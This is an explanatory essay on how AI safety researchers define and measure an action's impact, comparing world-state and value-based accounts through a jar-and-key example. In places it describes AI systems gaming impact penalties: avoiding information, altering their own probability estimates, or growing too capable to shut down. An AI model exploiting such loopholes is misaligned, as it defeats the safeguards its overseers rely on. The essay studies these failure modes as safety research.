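# What makes an action's impact large: how much the world changes, or how much the change matters to someone

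## Why does anyone need a definition of impact?

The impact of an action is, roughly, the size of the difference it makes. People judge impact every day without a definition, and mostly agree that moving house has a bigger impact than moving a chair. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety came to need a definition because designers would like to give a machine a job and have it leave everything else more or less as it was, which requires specifying what counts as a small enough change. Two competing accounts define impact as either the size of the change an action makes to the state of the world, or the difference it makes to how well somebody can get what they care about.

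### The cauldron and the pink cars

In *Low impact*, an explanatory page on the website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the practical problem with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The apprentice wants a cauldron filled and ends up with self-replicating brooms that fill it again and again. The brooms are following their order, and a machine designed to be as certain as possible that the cauldron is full has a reason to keep pouring. Yudkowsky's other example is an order to paint all cars pink, which a machine could carry out with ordinary paint or with self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is pink.

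One remedy is to add exceptions to the order, but *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes how the list keeps growing with the machine's power. The list starts with a ban on killing anyone, or inadvertently causing deaths. A more powerful machine could do other kinds of harm, so the designers add a ban on imprisoning people, then one on reducing their happiness or sense of liberty. The Arbital page gives two more reasons to doubt this approach. Which things matter is a question about values, and nobody knows a compact way to state the answer. A list of forbidden effects also covers only the harms its writers thought of, so it may fail once the machine can affect something new.

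The idea is therefore to tell the machine to avoid large side effects in general, whether or not anyone has listed them. If that worked, a badly chosen goal would do little damage, because the machine would make a few more paperclips or filter a few more messages and then stop. Yudkowsky hopes that "have few side effects" has a simple core that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training, while "avoid bad side effects" has no such core.

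### The penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the idea as a formula:

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the machine does its task, R measures the impact of its actions, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task. The machine does whatever gives the highest U. An impact penalty is a term like μR that lowers a machine's score in proportion to its measured impact.

Some invented numbers for the cauldron show how this works. Let u be the probability that the cauldron ends up full. One trip with a bucket gives u = 0.99 and R = 1. The legion of brooms gives u = 0.9999 and R = 1,000. Standing still gives zero for both. With μ = 0, the machine uses the brooms, because 0.9999 is more than 0.99. With μ = 0.001, the single trip scores 0.989 and the brooms score −0.0001, so the machine makes one trip. With μ = 1, the single trip scores −0.01, which is less than the zero for standing still,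 so the machine stands still. Any μ between about 0.00001 and 0.99 gives the sensible result of one trip, so choosing μ takes some care, but not much.

Getting R wrong matters much more. Suppose R counted every particle that an act affects. According to the Arbital page, even a twitch of the thumb exerts some infinitesimal force on atoms at the other side of the galaxy, so the bucket and the brooms would get the same enormous R. If that R is 1,000, and standing still is the baseline with an R of zero, the brooms score 0.0099 higher than the bucket whatever μ is. The machine sends the brooms when μ is below about 0.001 and does nothing when μ is above that, so no value of μ makes it choose one trip with a bucket.

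The form of the equation raises two smaller worries. The first is that a large enough gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein want the task utility u to have an upper limit that the machine can easily get close to, and the penalty R to have none. The second worry is that an unlimited penalty can dominate the agent's decisions. Yudkowsky recalls a proposal on a whiteboard in which the penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

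*Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), splits the work of building R into three parts. The designer needs a baseline to compare the result with, such as what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. The designer also needs a measure of how far the result is from the baseline, and a model the machine can use to predict what its action will do. All three are hard, but the two accounts of impact differ over the measure.

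### Two views of what R should measure

According to the world-state view, impact is the size of the difference an action makes to the state of the world. The Arbital page describes the universe as a long list of variables, each with a value, and a low-impact agent as one that disturbs few of them. This view is attractive because measuring impact doesn't require consulting anyone's preferences. But every action changes everything a little, so a defender of the view has to say which changes count and for how much. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that they really want "no important impact", and a defender has to explain what makes a change important without saying whom it is important to.

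The value-based view defines impact as the difference an action makes to how well some agent can get what it cares about. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a great deal to commuters who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else. The jam is physically the same for everyone, but its impact depends on the person and where they are trying to go. Anyone using this definition has to say whose goals count and learn enough about those goals to measure impact.

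The world-state view came first. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong's post *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed* sketched a numerical penalty for impact and asked readers for mathematical tools to make it rigorous. Armstrong observed that if a very powerful machine is loose in the world, its goal is the most important fact anyone has about the future, and it hardly matters who becomes the next president of the United States. This suggests a test for low impact, since a low-impact machine's goal would not be particularly important to know, and a world without the machine would look much the same. His example was a machine whose utility rises with every paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat, with a penalty for the difference between the futures expected with and without the machine. One commenter replied that giving a machine a huge penalty to minimise seemed likely to make it exert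 a great deal of power to do so.

Armstrong and Levinstein developed the idea into the 2015 paper that contains the formula above. Armstrong (2017) announced the paper to the AI alignment community in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. Most of its definitions compare features of the world, but one, an early form of the value-based view, depends on whether switching the machine on makes an expected difference according to any of a large set of utility functions, ideally a set that includes everything humans may care about. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky wrote that critics had mostly shot down Armstrong's suggestions, but that this was still progress compared with staring blankly at the problem.

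In 2018 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, proposed in *Worrying about the Vase* to penalise a machine in proportion to how much its actions change its beliefs about what each object around it is, except for a short list of permitted changes. Turning a vase into a heap of shards would count against it. Later that year he dropped this proposal and suggested measuring changes in what an agent can achieve instead. He argued for the new view in *Reframing Impact*, a series of fifteen essays published under the name TurnTrout (2019), one of which is titled "World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact".

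How impact is defined affects whether penalizing it can work as a safeguard. In the opening essay of *Reframing Impact*, Turner argues that a safeguard is pointless if it fails whenever the main plan fails. For many researchers, the main plan is to teach machines human values. A penalty might still work when that teaching fails if R can be measured from the world alone, but if R depends on what people care about, designers seem to need the knowledge of human values they hoped to do without. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on such measures, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she thought it was probably impossible to build a measure that is both value-neutral and useful. Turner holds that impact depends on goals, but still hopes to limit a machine's impact without telling it what human goals are.

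### The terms

A *world state* is a complete description of how things are at a time, in some chosen vocabulary. If the vocabulary covers only whether a room's lamp is on and whether its door is shut, "lamp on, door shut" is one of four world states. The vocabulary comes from an *ontology*, the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. A cook's ontology has a boiling kettle where a physicist's has molecules moving at various speeds. The choice of ontology affects the world-state view because a measure that adds up the movements of atoms might be zero for an agent that has concluded there are no atoms, only quarks.

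A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A commuter might give 10 to being home by six and 4 to being home by eight. According to the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the number represents how much the agent wants the outcome, which need not match how much pleasure or welfare it brings them. For example, a parent may give a high number to an outcome in which they lose a night's sleep but their sick child gets better.

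A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every state it might encounter, such as "take the train if the station is open, otherwise drive". *Expected utility* is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a commuter might assign a utility of 10 to getting home by six and 4 to getting home by eight. If the train gets the commuter home by six with probability 0.9, and by eight otherwise, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If driving gets the commuter home by six only half the time, and by eight otherwise, its expected utility is 7.

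*Attainable utility* is the highest expected utility an agent could reach from its present situation if it acted as well as possible. In symbols, for an agent with utility function u in state s,

AU(s) = max over π of E[ u | s, π ]

where π ranges over the policies open to the agent and E is the expected value. With only the train and the car to choose from, the commuter's attainable utility is 9.4 while the station is open and 7 once it has closed. It depends on what the commuter could do. Someone who in fact stays at the office until midnight had the same attainable utility at five o'clock as a colleague with the same preferences and the same trains who went straight home.

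The *null action* is the option of doing nothing, used to define a baseline. For a robot, it may be standing still. For a program that answers in text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string.

Technical papers usually combine these pieces in a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Naiff and Goel define rewards separately from the process, using reward functions that assign a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a given reward function, attainable utility is the optimal value V\*(s), the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it takes action a first and then acts optimally. If the journey home is treated as a single step, the commuter's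 Q\* at the open station is 9.4 for boarding the train and 7 for walking back to the car.

### The jar and the key

We can test every definition on one small world. A caretaker robot looks after a building that contains a sealed jar of 1,000 beads and the only key to a workshop. The robot can rearrange the beads once, into any of nine other arrangements, and it can drop the key down a drain. It may do either, both or neither, and nobody can undo what it does. The beads have ten possible arrangements and the key is either at hand or gone, so this world has 10 × 2 = 20 states. The robot starts with the beads in their original order and the key at hand, and its null action leaves both as they are.

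Two people have a stake in the building. Anna wants to use the workshop. She can attain 10 with the key and 2 without it, and she doesn't care about the beads. Bob cares about the order of the beads. He has 8 while they keep their original order and 0 in any of the other nine arrangements, and he has no use for the key.

| Beads | Key | Anna's attainable utility | Bob's attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
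| Original order | At hand | 10 | 8 |
| Any of the nine others | At hand | 10 | 0 |
| Original order | Down the drain | 2 | 8 |
| Any of the nine others | Down the drain | 2 | 0 |

Anna's 10 is the most she could get with the key, whether or not she ever opens the workshop. Bob can do nothing to improve his position, so the most he can attain is what he already has. Each of them scores outcomes on their own scale, so one of Anna's points is not necessarily worth one of Bob's.

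## Why do some vast changes seem trivial and some tiny ones momentous?

Rearranging the jar can move all 1,000 beads, while dropping the key down the drain moves one small piece of metal. Anna would still call losing the key the bigger event, and so would most people who have been locked out. Judgments like hers are the main reason to doubt that impact is just how much the world changes.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, imagines jumbling stars that nobody will ever be able to reach, which would change the state of the world enormously but wouldn't matter to us. In *Is It Hubris to Think We Matter?*, Fileva (2023) describes a time when all life on Earth has disappeared and gigantic cosmic explosions go on without making a difference to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that it matters little if every atom in the US president's body sits slightly to the left of where it would have been.

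Turner gave himself three minutes to list small changes that matter a lot and that his 2018 rule would misjudge. That rule measured changes in what objects are. His list includes losing your keys, failing a critical test in college, having your heart broken, losing much of your memory, taking a pill that makes you think murder is fine, and the torture of humans on Iniron, an invented planet far from Earth. He thinks he went wrong by replacing the hard question of why something feels like a big deal with the easier question of how different the world is. He accepts that something has to be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but many physical differences don't feel that way.

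### Do values explain it?

The simplest explanation is that an event is momentous if it affects something people value. People care whether humans are tortured, but not how unreachable stars are arranged.

TurnTrout tests this explanation by keeping the event the same and changing who judges it. XYZ is a robot from a civilisation of Pebblehoarders, who value collections of pebbles. One day all their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless. XYZ has lost everything that mattered to it, while humans would mostly worry about their relations with the Pebblehoarders. The news from Iniron horrifies humans but doesn't matter to XYZ, because no pebbles are affected. Anna and Bob differ in the same way. If the key is lost, Anna loses 8 points and Bob loses none, and the reverse is true if the beads are rearranged.

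XYZ is fictional, so its reactions are only what we would expect of a creature with those values. The human reactions are better evidence, but limited. Turner asked his friends strange questions like these, and warns that some of his conclusions may hold only for people like him.

Someone offered the pill today would probably be horrified, but they might see nothing wrong once they had taken it. If the size of an impact depends on a person's values, we have to decide whether to use the values they had before the change or the ones they had afterwards.

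### Do small changes matter because they cause large ones?

A defender of the world-state view can reasonably reply that the small changes on the list grow into large ones. Failing a test puts only a few different marks on paper, but it may change where someone lives and works for the next forty years. We can see that this effect is large without consulting the student's values.

*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) quotes a more dramatic case from the philosopher Kit Fine. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Pressing a button is a tiny movement, but the result would have been about as large a physical change as humans can cause.

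Fine used the example of Nixon pressing the button to object to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. According to Lewis, the claim "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is true if some world where he presses it and the holocaust follows is more similar to ours than any world where he presses it and no holocaust follows. Fine argued that a world where a small change stops the signal seems much closer to ours, so the theory makes an obviously true claim false.

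Lewis replied that there is more than one kind of similarity. The nuclear holocaust has overwhelming weight when people judge that a world would be "very different", but not in the kind of similarity that settles counterfactuals. That kind depends first on avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, then on matching our history perfectly for as long as possible, and then on avoiding even small violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing, even in matters that concern us greatly. The world with the holocaust requires one tiny miracle, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. The world where the signal vanishes requires a second miracle and still never matches ours perfectly again, so it is less similar.

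A defender of the world-state view has to specify a kind of similarity, because how different two worlds are depends on which kind is used. The kind Lewis uses for counterfactuals would be a bad measure of impact, because by that standard a world where Nixon starts a nuclear war is closer to ours than one where he presses the button and the signal fails.

Lewis also notes that after the signal fails, Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the wire is slightly warmer, and Nixon's gin bottle is emptier than it would have been. Lewis suspects these differences would grow. Nixon's memoirs might be more sanctimonious and affect a few hundred readers, some of whom might make different decisions at crucial moments. Given enough time, the failed press would also change countless details of the world, but it would still be a lucky escape. Large effects explain why an event is momentous only if they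 are the right kind. Someone who measures impact by how much the world changes could say that war is worse because it flattens cities, but would then need a reason to count cities and ignore many smaller details.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a large effect that seems not to count. A machine makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter chooses one candidate partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and that candidate wins. They think the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since all sorts of minor effects could have swung such a close election. They therefore look for measures based on changes that someone could predict.

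Suppose that, as far as the machine can tell, the candidate has a 50% chance of winning whether the voter eats apricots or biscuits. Choosing apricots then makes no predictable difference. But if the machine has studied the voter and knows that apricots raise the chance to 95% while biscuits lower it to 5%, choosing apricots has a large impact. Both accounts of impact can measure this predictable difference. On the world-state view, we compare the probabilities of different states of the world, and on the value-based view we compare expected utilities. The example doesn't favour either view, but it shows that an act can have little impact even when the election result that follows matters a great deal to the country.

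Large later effects also don't explain why jumbling the stars seems trivial, since that change is vast from the start. A defender of the world-state view could say that distant stars don't count, but would have to explain why.

### Do options explain it?

Another explanation is that a change is momentous when it opens or closes options. Someone who loses their keys can't get into the house, and someone locked in a room can't get out. Jumbling stars that no one can reach doesn't change anyone's options. This explanation looks promising because we might be able to count options without asking what anyone wants.

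The caretaker's building shows why counting options isn't enough. At the start, the robot can bring about any of the 20 states, including the one it is already in. Dropping the key leaves 10 within reach, because the robot can still put the beads in any of their ten arrangements. Rearranging the beads leaves only 2, because the beads then have to stay as they are and the robot can only keep or drop the key. By this count, rearranging the beads is the bigger event, which is the opposite of Anna's judgment.

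We could fix this by basing impact on which states we can reach, weighted by how much we care about them. Turner replies that this is just a more complicated version of his own theory, which measures impact by changes in attainable utility and so already includes what the agent cares about.

Bob's case is a problem for the explanation even with weights. He never had any choice about the beads, so rearranging them takes away none of his options, but he still loses 8 points. The news from Iniron could be similar. If no ship or message from Earth can ever reach the planet, people on Earth can take the same actions after hearing the news as before, but the news still seems terrible. An event can matter because it makes things worse, even if it doesn't change what anyone can do about it. Attainable utility can fall in such cases, because the best outcome someone can hope for may get worse while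 their choices stay the same.

### Can something be important without large effects?

Bob's beads and the news from Iniron suggest that an event can matter without causing much else to happen. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (2021), the philosopher Guy Kahane argues more generally that having a large causal influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for being important.

On Kahane's account, something's importance depends on how much difference it makes to the intrinsic value in some domain, compared with other things in that domain. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, apart from its effects. A domain can be as small as a sale or as large as the universe. A slip of the tongue that offends a client may be important to someone's career but not to their country's history.

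Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argued that humans might be very significant if there is no other intelligent life. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, disagrees about why people feel insignificant when they think about the size of the universe. He thinks they are troubled by their lack of causal power. He points out that writers who express this feeling describe how small and brief we are, and don't mention whether other civilisations exist. His own feeling of insignificance doesn't go away when he imagines an otherwise empty universe. But if we could control distant stars and shape the universe to our purposes, he expects we would feel rather pleased with ourselves.

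Kahane replies that this last example isn't a fair test, because someone who can bend the universe to their purposes can probably use that power to create something valuable. He proposes a device that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies, where there is no life and never could be. Its users would have enormous causal reach but wouldn't make anything better or worse. Kahane doubts that using it would cure anyone's sense of insignificance. If he is right, causal influence isn't sufficient for importance. Hughes says we covet power for its own sake, but Kahane answers that even power-hungry people want to control other people or gain status, and have no interest in moving rocks around.

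Kahane argues that causal influence isn't necessary for importance either. This requires him to answer a more moderate view, which he finds in the work of Robert Nozick and David Benatar, that an important event has a large causal effect that also makes a large difference to value. His best counterexample is a modestly pleasant life that ends with a short period of extraordinary suffering. The suffering can't affect any earlier part of the life, but it makes the life as a whole much worse, and anyone telling the story of that life would have to mention it.

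He also discusses Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his work after his death. Brod refused, and Kafka became one of the most influential writers of the twentieth century. Kahane accepts that an unread Kafka would have been less important, but thinks he would still have been an extraordinarily important literary figure. Armstrong and Levinstein, by contrast, think that if no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person very likely had a low impact. On Kahane's account, the Londoner could still have been important, for example by writing a masterpiece that nobody read.

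The suffering at the end of a life is the more convincing of these examples. An unread masterpiece supports Kahane only if we already agree that a book nobody reads can have great value, whereas almost everyone agrees that agony is bad for the person who feels it. But neither case shows that importance can exist without any physical change, because the suffering and the writing of the book are both events in the world. Neither has large effects on anything else. The examples are therefore enough to answer someone who thinks small changes matter only because they cause large ones, but they don't refute Turner's claim that something must be physically different.

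Kahane applies the same reasoning to the universe. If life on Earth is the only thing with intrinsic value, it determines the value of the whole universe, even if it affects nothing beyond the planet. Benatar argues that life here has no significance beyond Earth because nothing we do here has any effect beyond it. Kahane thinks this confuses making a difference to the universe as a whole with causing changes in other parts of it. In his later book *The Significance Impulse*, Josh Glasgow still concludes that we are bound to be cosmically insignificant. According to Sonoma State University's *Josh Glasgow, Professor of Philosophy, Publishes New Book*, he considers this good news, because being important does little for a person's well-being or the meaning of their life.

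### Are impact and importance the same thing?

Hughes and Kahane disagree partly about words. Hughes describes a body of warm, moist air that turns a tropical storm into a hurricane, which then hits land where no people or animals live. Meteorologists could call the air significant even though it affected nothing of value. Kahane accepts that people talk this way, just as they call a cogwheel important for a clock, but he thinks this kind of importance gives nobody a reason to care unless they already have some goal that depends on it. Hughes told The Irish Times, in *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, that no individual has much causal significance in the grand scheme of things, but that humanity may still be significant when it comes to value.

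Kahane's kind of importance also differs from the impact that a safety penalty should measure, because it depends on what else is happening. He says that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had stayed the same. That makes sense for importance but would be odd in a penalty. If the caretaker robot drops the key on the day the rest of the building burns down, the lost key is a less important part of that day's events, but Anna may still lose the same 8 points. A penalty that shrank because of the fire would let the robot do more damage whenever something worse was happening nearby.

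Kahane's view also differs from the value-based view of impact because he measures importance by intrinsic value, not by what some agent cares about. On the value-based view, losing the pebbles has a huge impact for XYZ. On Kahane's account, the pebbles' importance depends on whether they or the Pebblehoarders' lives have intrinsic value. Someone could therefore accept his arguments about planets and Kafka and still reject the idea that impact depends on an agent's goals.

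The examples show that an event's importance isn't simply the amount of physical change it involves, but they don't rule out using a physical measure as a safeguard for machines. Turner acknowledges that nobody had claimed the world-state theories explained our intuitions, and that their proponents weren't asking whether an event is a big deal. A designer could agree with Anna that the key matters more than the beads and still measure impact by changes in the world, as long as the measure gives the key enough weight. But it is hard to justify that weight without relying on what Anna wants.

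## Can impact be measured as a change in the state of the world?

To give the lost key more weight than the beads without consulting Anna, a defender of the world-state view needs a numerical measure of the difference between two descriptions of the world, one with the action and one without it. Researchers have suggested adding up the movements of atoms, counting the variables that change, or testing whether anyone could later tell that the machine had been running.

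### Atoms, variables and objects

On the Arbital page about low impact, Yudkowsky considers adding up the expected movement of every atom, compared with where it would have been if the machine had done nothing. The general form of this penalty is

R = E[ d(o, o₀) ]

where o is the outcome of the machine's plan, o₀ is the outcome of the null action, and d is the distance between them.

Suppose each bead in the jar weighs a tenth of a gram and moves 5 centimetres, while the key weighs 10 grams and falls 10 metres. If we use weight as a rough count of atoms, the beads score 100 × 5 = 500 gram-centimetres and the key scores 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. This agrees with Anna's ranking, but only because the drain is deep. If the key gets stuck 20 centimetres down, still out of her reach, it scores 200, less than the beads. If the robot weighs 50 kilograms, walking 10 metres across the building and staying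 there scores 50 million, far more than either the beads or the key.

An agent that stopped believing in atoms would need a new way to measure the distance between outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines a common language for describing possible universes, in which that distance is obvious whether the agent thinks in terms of atoms, quarks or chess moves, though he says this already sounds far from trivial. Even with such a language, the penalty would still depend on how far the key fell.

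We could instead count how many variables an action changes. With one variable for each bead and one for the key, rearranging the beads scores 1,000 and dropping the key scores 1. With one variable for the arrangement of all the beads and one for the key's location, each action scores 1. If we also record whether Anna can get into the workshop on each day of the next ten years, we add about 3,650 variables, and dropping the key changes all of them. All three descriptions are accurate, so the count depends on which one we choose.

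Turner's 2018 rule, which penalizes a machine for changes in its beliefs about what each object is, gives both actions a score of zero because the beads are still beads and the key in the drain is still a key. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, also lists being locked in a room and losing your sight as cases this rule gets wrong. Someone who goes blind loses a great deal, but the objects around them remain the same kinds of objects. Turner now thinks researchers use so many examples about vases because they are looking at the problem the wrong way.

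### How every action gets the same score

Counting also fails if the variables include everything an action physically affects. As with the bucket and the brooms, any movement exerts tiny forces that give every act the same enormous penalty, so the penalty doesn't help the machine choose among them.

Yudkowsky points out that designers might not notice this during training. A simple machine models moving a cup as affecting only the cup and perhaps the table, so it appears to choose plans with few side effects. Once it has learned enough physics, its model shows every action affecting everything else. The penalty then stops working, and by that time the machine may be too intelligent to shut down.

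Measuring how much each variable changes deals with the tiny forces, but it works poorly in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small differences soon grow into large ones. If the caretaker robot opens a window, then a year later almost every molecule in the atmosphere may be in a different place from where it would have been. A penalty for displacing molecules would already be close to the maximum the atmosphere can contribute, so causing a hurricane on purpose would add very little to it. Yudkowsky adds that a machine with this kind of penalty might build a system to control the weather so that its later actions wouldn't disturb the atmosphere again.

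Comparing probabilities doesn't automatically help. Armstrong and Levinstein compare how likely each possible world is if the machine comes on (X) with how likely it is if the machine stays off (¬X). The standard way to compare two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It becomes infinite if something possible under the first distribution is impossible under the second. A complete description of a world includes whether the machine is on, so no world is possible under both X and ¬X. Every machine therefore gets an infinite penalty, however careful it is. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a measure with an upper limit, but leave open whether any known one would work.

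### Billions of variables

Their main proposal avoids the problem by coarse-graining. They choose a long list of variables and treat two worlds as the same if every variable on the list has the same value in both. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think it would take millions or even billions of such variables to constrain a superintelligent machine. If V is a full set of values for the list, then

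R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

In words, we take every possible combination of values, ask how much switching on the machine changes its probability, and use the largest change.

The designers don't have to say which of these variables matter. The idea is that a machine can't gain great power without disturbing some of them, and each added variable makes it harder to avoid disturbing any. The definitions can also be rough. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist. But the designers have to leave out anything too closely connected to whether the machine is on. They can't include the machine's own electricity use, although they could include the whole county's if the machine's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

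This proposal removes the problem of distant particles, because a twitch of the thumb doesn't noticeably change the air pressure in Dhaka. But it makes R depend on which variables we list. In the caretaker's building, if we list how the beads are arranged and where the key is, rearranging the beads and dropping the key each have an R of 1. If we list only how many beads are in the jar and where the key is, rearranging the beads has an R of 0 and dropping the key still has an R of 1. Anna would agree with that result, but we got it by leaving out the arrangement of the beads, which Bob cares about.

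Armstrong and Levinstein hope to avoid such choices by including so many variables that it doesn't matter which ones they are. But adding unpredictable variables makes their formula worse. Suppose the list records whether humans are alive and how 30 coins land. The coins can land in 2³⁰ ways, so with the machine off each way has a probability of about one in a billion. Suppose the machine kills everyone and leaves the coins alone. The probability of each combination with humans alive drops from one in a billion to zero, and the probability of each combination with humans dead rises from zero to one in a billion. The largest change is therefore one in a billion, and so is R. A machine that spares everyone and makes all the coins land heads gets an R of almost 1, because it raises the probability of one combination from one in a billion to 1.

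Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. If we add up all the changes in probability and halve the total, killing everyone scores 1, as it should. But so does any other change to the listed variables that is certain to happen, such as turning on a lamp that would otherwise have stayed off. This makes the total a poor measure of how large an impact is, though it might still be acceptable for their purpose, which is to catch a machine before it starts to take over the world. They accept that a machine already in control could set the variables to whatever values it liked.

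### Charging only for effects the machine can foresee

The probabilities in the formula are the machine's own estimates, so R includes only effects that the machine can predict. It leaves out the election in the earlier example, which the machine's choice of breakfast happens to swing. It also leaves out any effects on the weather that the machine can't predict.

Suppose a storm will come next year if an odd number out of 100 coins show heads, and the machine can turn over one of them. Turning it over always changes whether the storm comes. But if there is even one other coin the machine knows nothing about, the chance of a storm is one half whatever it does, so R is zero. If it can guess each of the other 99 coins with 90% confidence, turning its own coin over changes the probability of a storm by 0.8⁹⁹, or about one in four billion. The machine could cause a storm on purpose only if it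 could guess every coin almost perfectly, and its R would then be close to 1.

AI Impacts describes stories in which a machine in a box says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends in factories with the power to kill us all. It argues that chaos makes it impossible for any intelligence to predict every step of such a chain. If that's right, even very capable machines couldn't use long chaotic chains to do harm, and an impact penalty could ignore those chains with little loss.

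Yudkowsky worries that this repair confuses what the machine knows with what happens. He asks whether it would be all right to release poisons into the environment as long as you didn't know who would get hurt. Suppose a poison will kill exactly one of a city's million inhabitants, and nobody can tell which. Each person's risk of dying rises by one in a million, so if we take the largest change for any one person, R is 0.000001. If we measure how many people the poison kills, R is 1, because that number is certain to go from zero to one. So the objection doesn't apply to every measure of foreseeable effects, but designers have to think of the right totals to include. That is a difficulty because they turned to measuring impact when they didn't trust themselves to list every harm.

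The repair also gives the machine a reason to avoid information. Suppose it has to turn over its coin to do its job. Its R is zero if it doesn't look at the other 99 coins and 1 if it does, even though the weather will be the same either way. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the machine might also alter the part of itself that estimates the probabilities. They are not fully reassured by the answer that a machine committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too.

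### Could anyone tell the difference?

Armstrong and Levinstein also try defining low impact as being undetectable, like the forgotten inhabitant of nineteenth-century London. They imagine an ideal reasoner who examines the state of the world at some later time, such as fifty years after the machine comes on. If g is something the reasoner might observe then and b is background knowledge, the penalty is

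R = E′( | P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) | )

where P is the ideal reasoner's probability and E′ is the machine's own estimate. The machine should aim for zero, which means that the reasoner couldn't tell whether the machine had ever been on.

But a reasoner with complete evidence might always be able to tell. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest giving the reasoner a random sample of the evidence and measuring what fraction the reasoner needs before one answer is expected to look more than ten times as likely as the other. A machine that has transformed the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small fraction is enough. They call this fraction R. A working penalty would have to rise as R falls.

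Suppose there are 1,001 records of the caretaker's building, one for each bead and one for the key, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the robot moved every bead, the reasoner needs only one record to pass the ten-to-one mark. If it dropped the key, the reasoner needs about 93, because a small sample will probably miss the only one that changed. By this measure, dropping the key is a much smaller event than moving the beads.

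The measure also misses harm that resembles what happens anyway. A city of a million people might have 8,000 deaths in an ordinary year, give or take about 90. A poison that kills one person would barely change that total. Someone who saw only the total, and thought it equally likely that the poison had or hadn't been released, would guess correctly about 50.2% of the time.

Armstrong and Levinstein's last suggestion is to compare the overall shapes of the two distributions. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong points out that if he played chess against the computer Deep Blue, he would know little about the moves but would know that he was going to lose. A powerful machine similarly tends to steer many possible futures towards the same kind of result, so a narrower range of futures than usual might be a sign of high impact. However, measuring how spread out a set of worlds is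 already requires a distance between them. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that a machine might produce a distribution with the right shape that still consists almost entirely of worlds devoted to its own goal.

### Is there a neutral way to compare two worlds?

*Distance Functions are Hard* says that people trying to define low impact often have the naive idea of using a distance between counterfactual worlds, but that it seems very difficult to compare such worlds in a principled way. One principle would be to count the properties that two worlds share. Quine (1969) mentions this as a hasty first attempt to define similarity in general, and a theorem explains what goes wrong with it.

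Satosi Watanabe called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. In a world that contains only a duckling and two swans, A and B, each property picks out some of the three birds, and there are seven ways to pick out at least one. "Is a bird" picks out all three and "is a swan" picks out A and B, so the two swans share two properties. But the duckling and A also share two, because both are birds and both satisfy "is either the duckling or A". In the same way, any two of the birds share two properties, and each has two that the other lacks.

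In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Ben Blumson measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. For any two of the birds, this is 2 / (2 + 2 + 2), or one third. Blumson quotes Nelson Goodman's essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* for the general rule that in a universe of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. The caretaker's building has 20 possible states, so any two of them share 2¹⁸, or 262,144, properties. The state with the key gone, the state with the beads in a different order, and the state in which the robot has done both all resemble the original state to a degree of exactly one third.

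Blumson considers several ways to count only real properties, and so exclude ones like "is either the duckling or A", but argues that they don't solve the problem. If we count only the most specific properties, each thing has just one and shares it with nothing that differs from it, so different things don't resemble each other at all. The metaphysician David Armstrong allowed properties joined by "and" but not by "or". A red, round ball then has the property "red and round". But being red is the same as being either red or both red and round, so the rule against "or" excludes "red", unless "red" and "red and round" are the same property. Each thing again ends up with only one property.

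Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but give some more weight. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others, while Goodman thought the weights reflect how important a property is to someone. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator may notice their shape and colour, the pilot cares more about how heavy they are, and the passengers care about the bags' destinations and owners.

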